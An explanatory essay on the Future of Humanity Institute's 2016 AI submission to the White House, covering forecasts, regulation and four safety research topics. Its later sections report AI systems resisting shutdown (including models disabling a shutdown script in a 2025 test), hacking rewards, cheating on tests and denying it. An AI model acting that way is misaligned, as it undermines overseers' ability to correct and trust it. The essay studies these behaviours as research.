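# The Future of Humanity Institute's 2016 Submission to the White House on Artificial Intelligence

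## The 2016 White House request and the institute that answered it

In June 2016 the White House asked the public how the United States should prepare for artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for computer systems that do things people usually think require intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, sent a short reply under the name of its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom and his colleagues wrote that advanced AI could one day pose serious risks to human society, but that it was far too early to regulate AI on those grounds. They asked the government to fund research on making such systems safe and to keep in touch with the groups that study where the technology might lead. The submission is of interest now because it records what one of the groups most worried about advanced AI wanted the government to do about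 it in 2016.

### The request

The request came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 and which advises the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across executive branch departments.

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced in a blog post that OSTP would co-host four public workshops on AI (Fortune, 2016). Inside Privacy (2016), a legal blog, listed the topics, places and dates: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and near-term social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. OSTP added a fifth workshop during the series.

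The same announcement created the NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, to which FHI would address one of its two recommendations. The subcommittee's main product that year was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House published on 12 October with a companion plan for federally funded research. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Department of Transportation and the Central Intelligence Agency, and so did seven offices of the president's staff. The subcommittee coordinated and advised but had no rule-making role. Part of its job was to watch for milestones in the technology.

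The largest such milestone would be general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. No such system existed in 2016, when AI was "narrow" and each system did one kind of job, such as translating text or labelling photographs.

On 27 June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices. A request for information invites public comments in writing before an agency settles a policy. People had until 22 July to reply by web form, fax or post. Answering was voluntary and unpaid, and OSTP would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words. The request listed eleven topics, and respondents could address as few as they liked if they gave the topic numbers. Topic 1 covered the legal and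 governance implications of AI, topic 3 its safety and control, and topic 6 the research gaps that most needed filling to advance the field and benefit the public. Other topics included jobs and the economy, university training, data sets and incentive prizes, and topic 11 covered anything else OSTP should hear.

Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September. The collected volume, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy [OSTP], 2016), prints them unedited. One citizen's entire answer was "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably a slip for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Another suggested putting the questions to the AI. Boeing, Google, the US Chamber of Commerce and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also replied. The total of 161 is a count of entries, not people, since one contributor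 has three in a row and a student's paragraph appears twice. By comparison, when OSTP asked for comments on a national AI plan in early 2025, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 of them.

Other respondents besides FHI wrote about the long term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, searched the volume of responses for passages on safety and long-run outcomes. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts fourteen responses, two of them by MIRI's own staff. The excerpts are a sample, not a survey, and several of the respondents quoted, including the Chamber of Commerce, raised concerns about these topics in order to dismiss them.

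### The Future of Humanity Institute in 2016

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a gift to Oxford from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, that covered the institute's first three years. FHI belonged to both the Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School, a group of research institutes that Martin had also funded. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and were to study very large questions about the future of civilisation without the usual academic pressures.

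The institute spent its first several years mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, with a growing interest in global catastrophes, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its earliest researchers. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive task. The book has sold more than 250,000 copies, according to the case study that Oxford entered in REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research.

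In 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was writing, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical safety research, which is research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend and remain open to correction. This work calls for computer scientists and mathematicians, and FHI kept it separate from "AI strategy", its name for questions of policy and politics.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 24 people at the end of 2016, a third more than the year before, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. That figure includes research associates and support staff, so the number of full-time researchers was smaller. Its researchers met colleagues from DeepMind every week and held a joint seminar with them every month, alternating between Oxford and London. The connection went back to 2011, when Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, spoke at an FHI conference.

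The best-known result of the collaboration was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards for its actions and comes to favour those that have scored well. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol that March, had improved in this way by playing against itself. Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to interrupt such a system repeatedly without the system learning from the interruptions. The submission includes this problem as one of four research topics.

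FHI replied to the White House jointly with the Strategic AI Research Centre, a venture of the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, names Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the venture's leaders. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, funded the venture with a £1 million grant. According to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that the submission later recommended to the government as a source of advice.

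The second signature adds less than it might seem to, because Bostrom directed both bodies and FHI recruited the centre's policy research fellow, Miles Brundage. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, reproduces the centre's project summary, which proposes working out policies for governments and companies well before anyone builds AI that surpasses people in most domains. The summary also warns that "unregulated and unconstrained development could incur significant dangers", which is somewhat at odds with a submission opposed to regulation. The two are compatible if the centre's task was to have rules ready for later, and the summary does mention safety strategies that might take decades to put in place.

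### The closure in 2024

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, and the university and the institute have described the reasons differently. In its closing statement, the institute wrote of "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sandberg described the last years as "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", a phrase quoted by the Oxford Times (2024).

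The university was vaguer in public. In a statement printed in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, it said that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided, after such a review, to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. Former staff told Ough they believed the faculty had set out to stifle them, but he also reports criticism of the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom's partner in the joint centre, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

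In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, along with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. By Bostrom's account, the university also told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part in the institute's closure. Oxford has not contradicted him. Neither side's stated reasons for the closure concerned the quality of the institute's work on AI, and the university acknowledged an "important contribution to this emerging field" in its statement.

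### The submission as a document

FHI's reply appears in the published volume as Respondent 97, directly before DeepMind's. The heading names only Bostrom. The text is in the first person plural except in a list of institutes founded to deal with the risks of AI, which includes the one "led by myself", so Bostrom presumably wrote the reply or at least approved the wording. It is about 1,150 words long, excluding references, a little over half of OSTP's limit.

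The submission cites twelve references, nine of them dated 2016. A government official checking its claims about AI safety would have been reading work that was mostly months old. Four of the references have an author from FHI, and much of the rest came from groups that the submission names as also working on AI safety, including Google Brain, OpenAI and MIRI.

Bostrom and his colleagues began with their credentials. They described a group with backgrounds in computer science, political science, philosophy, engineering, mathematics and computational neuroscience, and wrote that in the past year they had served as informal advisers to:

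- two AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and OpenAI;
- the UK Prime Minister's Office;
- the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies;
- foreign ministries, including those of Finland, Japan and Singapore.

It is hard to judge how much advice this amounted to. FHI's annual review confirms consultations with the Prime Minister's Office, IARPA and the Finnish foreign ministry, but for the two Asian countries it records visits from Japan's trade and industry ministry and the office of Singapore's prime minister. The review covers calendar year 2016, while the submission covers roughly the twelve months before July, and both lists are openly incomplete. Even so, they show that a small institute had unusually good access to governments.

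The White House submission was a routine part of that activity. In the same year, Cotton-Barratt gave written and oral evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, which cited the evidence in a report on robotics and AI, and another colleague testified to a committee of the European Parliament. The annual review mentions the White House submission in one sentence, at the end of the paragraph on governments.

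After the credentials, the submission summarises its two recommendations, answers topics 3 and 6, and then repeats the recommendations with names of people and organisations to contact. It does not answer the other nine topics, including topic 1, on law and governance, where a reader might have looked for the institute's view of regulation. Bostrom and his colleagues gave that view in two sentences under safety and control instead.

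## The case for concern about advanced AI, and against regulating it yet

Bostrom and his colleagues put their case for concern into three paragraphs under topic 3, safety and control, and used a fourth to say what the government should do about it. The argument has six steps:

1. AI has made "rapid strides", but current systems do narrow tasks well and lack the generality of human intelligence. The submission cites nothing for this, and in 2016 hardly anyone would have asked for a source.
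2. Human-level intelligence, or something beyond it, "might be possible in the decades to come". The support is a survey of AI experts that Bostrom had helped to run.
3. Without significant research on safety and control, it may eventually become difficult to ensure that AI systems behave as their designers intended. The only support is a reference to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
4. If the systems are advanced enough, such accidents "could pose serious risks to human society". The support is a list of people who share the concern: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and six AI researchers.
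5. Regulating AI because of these concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since current systems are far too weak to threaten society on that scale and may remain so for decades.
6. The government should support safety research now. Bostrom and his colleagues did not say how long the research would take, which matters if the danger is decades away.

The submission gives the least explanation for the claim that most needs it, that capable systems may do the wrong thing. MIRI's own reply to the White House included a fuller version, taken from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad even though the system did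 exactly what its designers asked. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with its task. Neither point requires the system to be conscious or hostile.

MIRI also argued that it is prudent to begin now, because nobody knows when the breakthroughs will come and researchers can already work on several of the problems.

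The list of names shows that people within the field also worry about AI, though it doesn't show that they are right. It includes two co-founders of DeepMind, Hassabis and Shane Legg, although DeepMind's own reply to OSTP contains nothing about losing control of advanced systems. The reply describes AI as "a tool that we humans will design, control and direct".

FHI's submission uses restrained language. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the titles of two cited works, and extinction is never mentioned. Bostrom had been much blunter in his 2014 book, where he argued that the first superintelligence might gain enough power to shape the future alone, that its goals need not resemble human ones, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. He thought existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome.

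FHI was still working on the subject in 2016. According to its annual review, Bostrom finished a paper in April on races between AI developers and scenarios in which a single power becomes dominant. In December, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* what policy should aim for if superintelligence is on its way. FHI therefore probably chose to make the July submission mild for its government audience. That choice was defensible, since a modest chance of serious accidents is enough to justify some research funding. But an official who read only the submission would not have learned how large a disaster FHI had in mind.

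### The survey behind the dates

Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a system, assuming science continued without major disruption. They also assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being existential catastrophe.

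| Group | Replies | Median year, 10% chance | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
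| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The submission summarized this by saying that "most respondents" expect AI of this kind before 2050. That is fair for the pooled sample if "expect" means "think at least as likely as not". It is less clear for the most-cited authors, whose median was 2050. If "expect" means something like 90% confidence, the pooled median is 2075.

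Of the 170 pooled replies, 72 (about 42%) came from people at the two conferences on general intelligence, who had attended because they thought general AI a worthwhile aim. FHI had hosted or organised both events. The invitation also told people that Bostrom would use the answers in his book, which may have put off those who thought the topic silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire".

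To check for this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, pressed them by personal email, and got three more answers. Those answers gave no sign that the other non-respondents expected later dates, but, as Müller and Bostrom accepted, three answers cannot settle the matter. Bostrom himself wrote in the 2014 book that the medians reflected too little probability of late arrival.

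Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed a different sample in 2016. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see a threat, but he had not asked them about danger. Russell was among those who answered "more than 25 years".

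The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put human-level AI around 2040 and gave superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years. Many of them could also have chosen "more than 25 years" in the other survey.

### The government's forecast

The National Science and Technology Council cited the Müller and Bostrom survey in its October report, including the finding that half the respondents saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Yet the report's covering letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match human intelligence broadly within 20 years (by 2036). The main text puts general AI "at least decades" away and attributes this view to a consensus of private-sector experts, but gives no source for that consensus.

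A rough calculation shows how far apart the two are. If the probability rises in a straight line between the pooled medians, the chance by 2036 is

10% + 40% × (2036 − 2022) / (2040 − 2022) ≈ 41%.

The same sum for the most-cited authors is about 28%. These numbers are only indications, because medians from different questions do not strictly form one person's forecast, but both are too high to count as "very unlikely".

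The officials discounted the survey because they considered such predictions highly uncertain and often too optimistic. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The officials also saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. President Obama took a similar view that autumn in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI excerpted, saying general AI might be three decades away, or five, "if ever".

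Hibbard (2016) did not find this prudent. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he mocked the report for comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, and suspected that officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Later surveys produced quite different dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) polled machine learning researchers using a harder test, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within about 45 years, or by around 2061. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put much the same question to 2,778 researchers in late 2023, in the largest survey of its kind. The 50% date was now 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar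 survey the year before.

Such figures deserve caution even with a large sample. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could take over every *task* and when they could take over every *occupation*. The questions are nearly the same, but the 50% date for occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for tasks. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

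AI in December 2026 does not yet meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but it is much closer than the 2016 report led readers to expect. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's models have also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in mathematical analysis open since 1991. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. These tests also cover only work done at a computer, and most professions involve more than that.

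The survey median of 2040 therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps late. The forecast of "very unlikely" by 2036 looks worse, although it still has almost ten years to run. The officials listed signs that general AI might be approaching. These included a single method that handles applications which used to need separate ones, and a system that could transfer its skill in translating English to Spanish to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, now do both. The officials' other example was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine chores, a different kind of test because it requires a body.

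DeepMind's forecast has proved the least accurate. In its 2016 reply, DeepMind predicted that AI would need "several decades" before it could even begin to take account of social and cultural nuance, which chatbots now do every day. FHI claimed only that human-level AI "might be possible in the decades to come", which was so cautious that it was unlikely to be proved wrong.

### What the sceptics said

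Several respondents told the White House that worries like FHI's were misplaced. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book", and that false perceptions of threat should not hold research back. It gave no figures. In Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows, three quarters of those who replied expected superintelligence eventually. They were sceptical that it would come soon, but FHI had not claimed that it would.

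The AAAI made a better argument when it said that losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. If so, ordinary safety engineering would be enough, because engineers could study the failure, fix the design and try again. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell (2016) explained why it might not be. The risk, they argued, comes from deploying an optimisation process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", with effects that may be unpredictable and irreversible. Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still correct the machine. The main disagreement is over whether AI will ever be capable enough to prevent a second attempt, which neither side could settle in 2016.

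The US Chamber of Commerce had told OSTP that fears of rogue AI depend on the assumption that machines can become sentient. Dafoe and Russell also answered this objection, in effect, by writing that the danger need not involve any "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". FHI's submission does not depend on one either.

Writing in *Public Interest Comment* for the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy organisation in Washington, Hagemann (2016) objected that nobody had identified any "quantifiable risk" of a runaway AI. He relied on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. He concluded that officials should avoid alarming language and treat doomsday scenarios with "dismissive skepticism".

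Hagemann was right that there were no odds to cite. The 18% in Müller and Bostrom's survey is an average of opinions, and FHI did not use it. But a new kind of accident never has a track record, so requiring one before acting would rule out preparing for anything unprecedented. FHI was also asking for something Hagemann did not oppose. He quoted with approval a Future of Life Institute statement that the best course is to support AI safety research without slowing the technology.

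The officers of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI worried more about hype. They wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive, and that the press gave too much space to "celebrity non-experts". People who overrate AI may use it carelessly, and the disappointment that follows can turn the public against the whole field. FHI stated that current systems were narrow, but it also followed the practice the officers criticized by beginning its list of worried people with a physicist and two businessmen.

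### The advice against regulation

Bostrom and his colleagues at FHI opposed only regulation "due to these concerns", meaning the long-term ones, and took no position on rules for self-driving cars or biased hiring software. Their only reason was that existing systems could not do damage on the relevant scale. That supports calling such regulation "premature", but they gave no reason for calling it "undesirable", a word that suggests the rules would themselves do harm.

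MIRI also recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" and explained its reasons more fully. It argued that experts disagreed widely about the future of AI and that the technology could save lives in the near term. It also worried that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and wanted policymakers to use incentives to get them to cooperate.

Two of the organisations most worried about advanced AI thus agreed with the Chamber of Commerce on regulation. The National Science and Technology Council reported a general consensus among respondents against broad regulation "at this time". Some respondents who wanted more government action doubted superintelligence or had other worries. The AAAI asked for model laws on responsibility for AI decisions, and thought the government should consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so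 people could keep control. Boeing suggested licensing AI systems as states license drivers. Hibbard wanted compulsory disclosure of what advanced systems are for and how they work.

The advice to hold off on regulation did not last. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside FHI under Allan Dafoe and became independent in 2021. In 2023, Markus Anderljung of the centre and colleagues elsewhere proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report on them, and consider requiring licences. They did not think industry self-regulation would be enough.

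MIRI moved further, with its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, telling the US Senate that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like our current understanding would end in a loss of control, and that the United States could act immediately to reduce the risk. When a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed federal oversight of extreme AI risks, MIRI (2024) urged them to pay attention to models that act on their own, for example by copying themselves out of a developer's control. It noted that models can do this even when the user is well-intentioned and well-informed.

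Bostrom has been more ambivalent. In his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considered the interests of people now alive, most of whom will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously. In many of his models, these people do best if developers move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

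The best defence of the 2016 position is that nobody knew at the time what to regulate. FHI's research topics mostly concerned systems that learn from rewards, and the language models that later prompted calls for regulation did not exist. A law passed in 2017 would probably have targeted the wrong systems, and agencies would have had few people able to enforce it. It might also have confirmed the AAAI's fear that talk of superintelligence would lead to curbs on ordinary research, and turned computer scientists against safety work just as it was becoming respectable.

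But governments are slow, and "may not be for decades" was a weak reason to tell one to wait. Seven years later, researchers at the centre that had grown out of FHI were proposing licences. FHI could also have suggested steps short of regulation in 2016, such as agencies hiring technical staff with future rules in mind, or developers reporting their largest projects in confidence. Neither step would have required anyone to know what advanced AI would look like.

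On balance, the advice not to restrict AI research in 2016 seems right, but "extremely premature and undesirable" seems too strong. Bostrom and his colleagues did not say what would have to change before rules stopped being premature, so an official could have taken the phrase as a settled objection to regulation.

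## The four research topics the submission put forward

Under topic 6, Bostrom and his colleagues named four places to start on safety research: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and value learning. They called them "shovel ready", a term usually used for construction projects that can begin as soon as they are funded. For each, they gave a one-sentence question, one or two references, and a sentence on what an answer would make possible.

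Two of the four topics also appear in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had posted the month before. They discussed accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The last two examples below are not from their paper.

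| Problem | Example | In *Concrete Problems* | In the submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess shuts its eyes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | A robot throws out a lost phone because nobody has time to check every item | Yes | Yes |
| Negative side effects | A robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Yes | No |
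| Safe exploration | A robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Yes | No |
| Distributional shift | Habits from the office turn out to be dangerous in a factory | Yes | No |
| Interruptibility | A robot learns to avoid the places where people switch it off | In passing | Yes |
| Value learning | A robot mistakes a person's lapses for their wishes | In passing | Yes |

FHI said it had picked topics with "special promise for addressing long term concerns". This may explain why it left out safe exploration and distributional shift, which Amodei and colleagues noted already had a sizable literature. The omission of side effects is harder to explain, since a very capable system that ignores everything outside its task is close to what Bostrom feared in his 2014 book. Another respondent, X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, endorsed all five of the original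 problems in the volume that OSTP published.

### Scalable oversight

One research topic is how to keep a learning system behaving as intended when feedback "becomes sparse or disappears", since people cannot check everything it does. The submission refers to a 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning by Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives reward feedback throughout. In Christiano's version, it receives this feedback in only some episodes (complete attempts at the task) but is judged on its performance in all of them.

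Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which draws heavily on the essay. The simplest approach is to learn only from the episodes with a visible reward, but this is slow. To learn almost as fast as if every episode had one, the system has to find easily checked signs that predict the true reward. If the cleaning robot's true reward comes from a detailed inspection, the robot might discover that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result quite well, and later that looking for visible dirt does too. In one variant, the system also chooses which episodes to ask about.

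Amodei and colleagues hoped this set-up would encourage openness. A robot that hid a mess under the rug would break the link between the owner's reaction and the true reward, and lose a useful signal. This works only if the occasional detailed inspection includes checking under the rug.

Christiano's essay posed a problem and reported no experiments, but experiments soon followed. Christiano and colleagues described the best-known ones in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They hid the score from programs learning Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and had people compare short clips of the programs' behaviour. A reward model fitted to those comparisons then graded most of the behaviour. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear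 how to write a reward by hand.

Companies later used the same method to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies rewards for far more answers than people could read. Developers also use automatic tests and other AI models as graders. In this sense, researchers have largely solved the problem as FHI stated it.

The remaining problem is harder because a person reviewing a day's work by a software agent may not be able to tell whether the work is good. A model fitted to that person's verdicts will reproduce their mistakes. FHI assumed in its question that correct verdicts exist and are only rare, so the question does not cover this problem.

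### Interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagined a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside.

Suppose that sorting earns 1, fetching earns 1.5 and a shutdown earns nothing. The designers want the robot to go out. But with the interruptions, a trip earns on average

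½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75,

which is less than 1, so the robot learns to stay inside. With these numbers it will do so whenever the chance of an interruption is above one in three. The designers chose sensible rewards, but the robot has learned to treat their interventions as part of the task. For the same reason, a more capable system might learn to disable its off switch.

Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should temporarily replace the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with another. The learning algorithm registers the change as the robot's own decision to come in, and must then avoid learning the wrong lesson from it. They call a system safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, its own policy keeps getting closer to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

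Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms add the immediate reward *r* to an estimate of what the next situation, *s′*, is worth, multiplied by a discount factor γ because later rewards count for less:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where the maximum is the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it.
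- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s′*, *a*), where *a* is the action the robot really does take next.

Without discounting, Q-learning gives being outside a value of 1.5, because fetching a box is the best thing to do there even if someone often prevents it. Sarsa's value is 0.75 because it includes the effect of the interruptions, so of the two, only Q-learning meets the definition. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa with a small change that makes it use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the override forced on it. They also proved that a version of the definition can hold for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate.

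FHI told the White House that solving this problem would ensure that "even high capability AI systems can be halted in an emergency". The 2016 result fell far short of that, because it describes what happens in the limit, after unlimited learning. For the learning algorithms, the proofs also assume that the system can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The off switch must sometimes fail early on, because a system that people always stopped in some situation might never learn what to do there, but its chance of working must rise towards certainty. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but treated the problem as part of a larger one, corrigibility, which means building an advanced system that lets its makers correct their mistakes.

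The result also applies poorly to today's systems. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether "policy-search" methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safe in their sense. Developers now largely use such methods to train language models.

A language model may also resist shutdown without ever having experienced one, because it can read that a shutdown is coming and infer that the shutdown would leave its task unfinished. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian nonprofit, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script, in some cases after being explicitly told to let it run, while others complied. Those models are now old, and the setting was artificial. Still, this was the behaviour FHI had asked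 about, and it arose in a way the cited paper does not address.

### Reward hacking

The submission's question about reward hacking is muddled. It asks for algorithms that "avoid destructive solutions by taking their objective very literally", but taking the objective literally is the problem. The submission then gives a clearer example, in which a system might cause problems to earn rewards for solving them.

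The reference is to a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite what it observes. They then asked which of four idealised agents, all free of any limit on computing power, would use it:

- An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward for ever.
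- An agent with a fixed goal shows itself the observations that count as reaching the goal.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations shows itself something easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

For the reward-seeking agent there is a simple calculation. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and *m* the average reward it expects from honest work if it does have one. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pm* + (1 − *p*), even if everything goes perfectly in the case where there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

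*p* > 1 / (2 − *m*).

The threshold is about 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average and about 91% if it earns 0.9, so an agent that does badly at its real task needs less evidence before it cheats.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own code. They argued that, under certain conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if something changes its code. If they are right, reward hacking and resistance to shutdown are closely connected, though the submission lists them as separate topics.

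This work is theoretical, and Ring and Orseau mostly offered "arguments" rather than proofs. The knowledge-seeking agent is not much of a solution either, since it would have no particular reason to clean an office. Hibbard, who also replied to the White House, suggested a different remedy in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He proposed defining what the agent values in terms of its model of the world, not its raw observations. The agent would then have no reason to deceive itself, but the approach depends on the model being accurate.

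Researchers can now measure reward hacking in working products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

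Such a wide range suggests that developers can do a good deal about the problem. But it doesn't show that the best models are safe, because 25 scenarios are few and a capable model may recognise a test. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had already proposed planting loopholes as "trip wires" and warned that a sufficiently capable agent might notice them and do harm elsewhere.

Other tests from 2026 were less encouraging. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Ring and Orseau's delusion box leaves out this problem because nobody asks its agents about their behavior.

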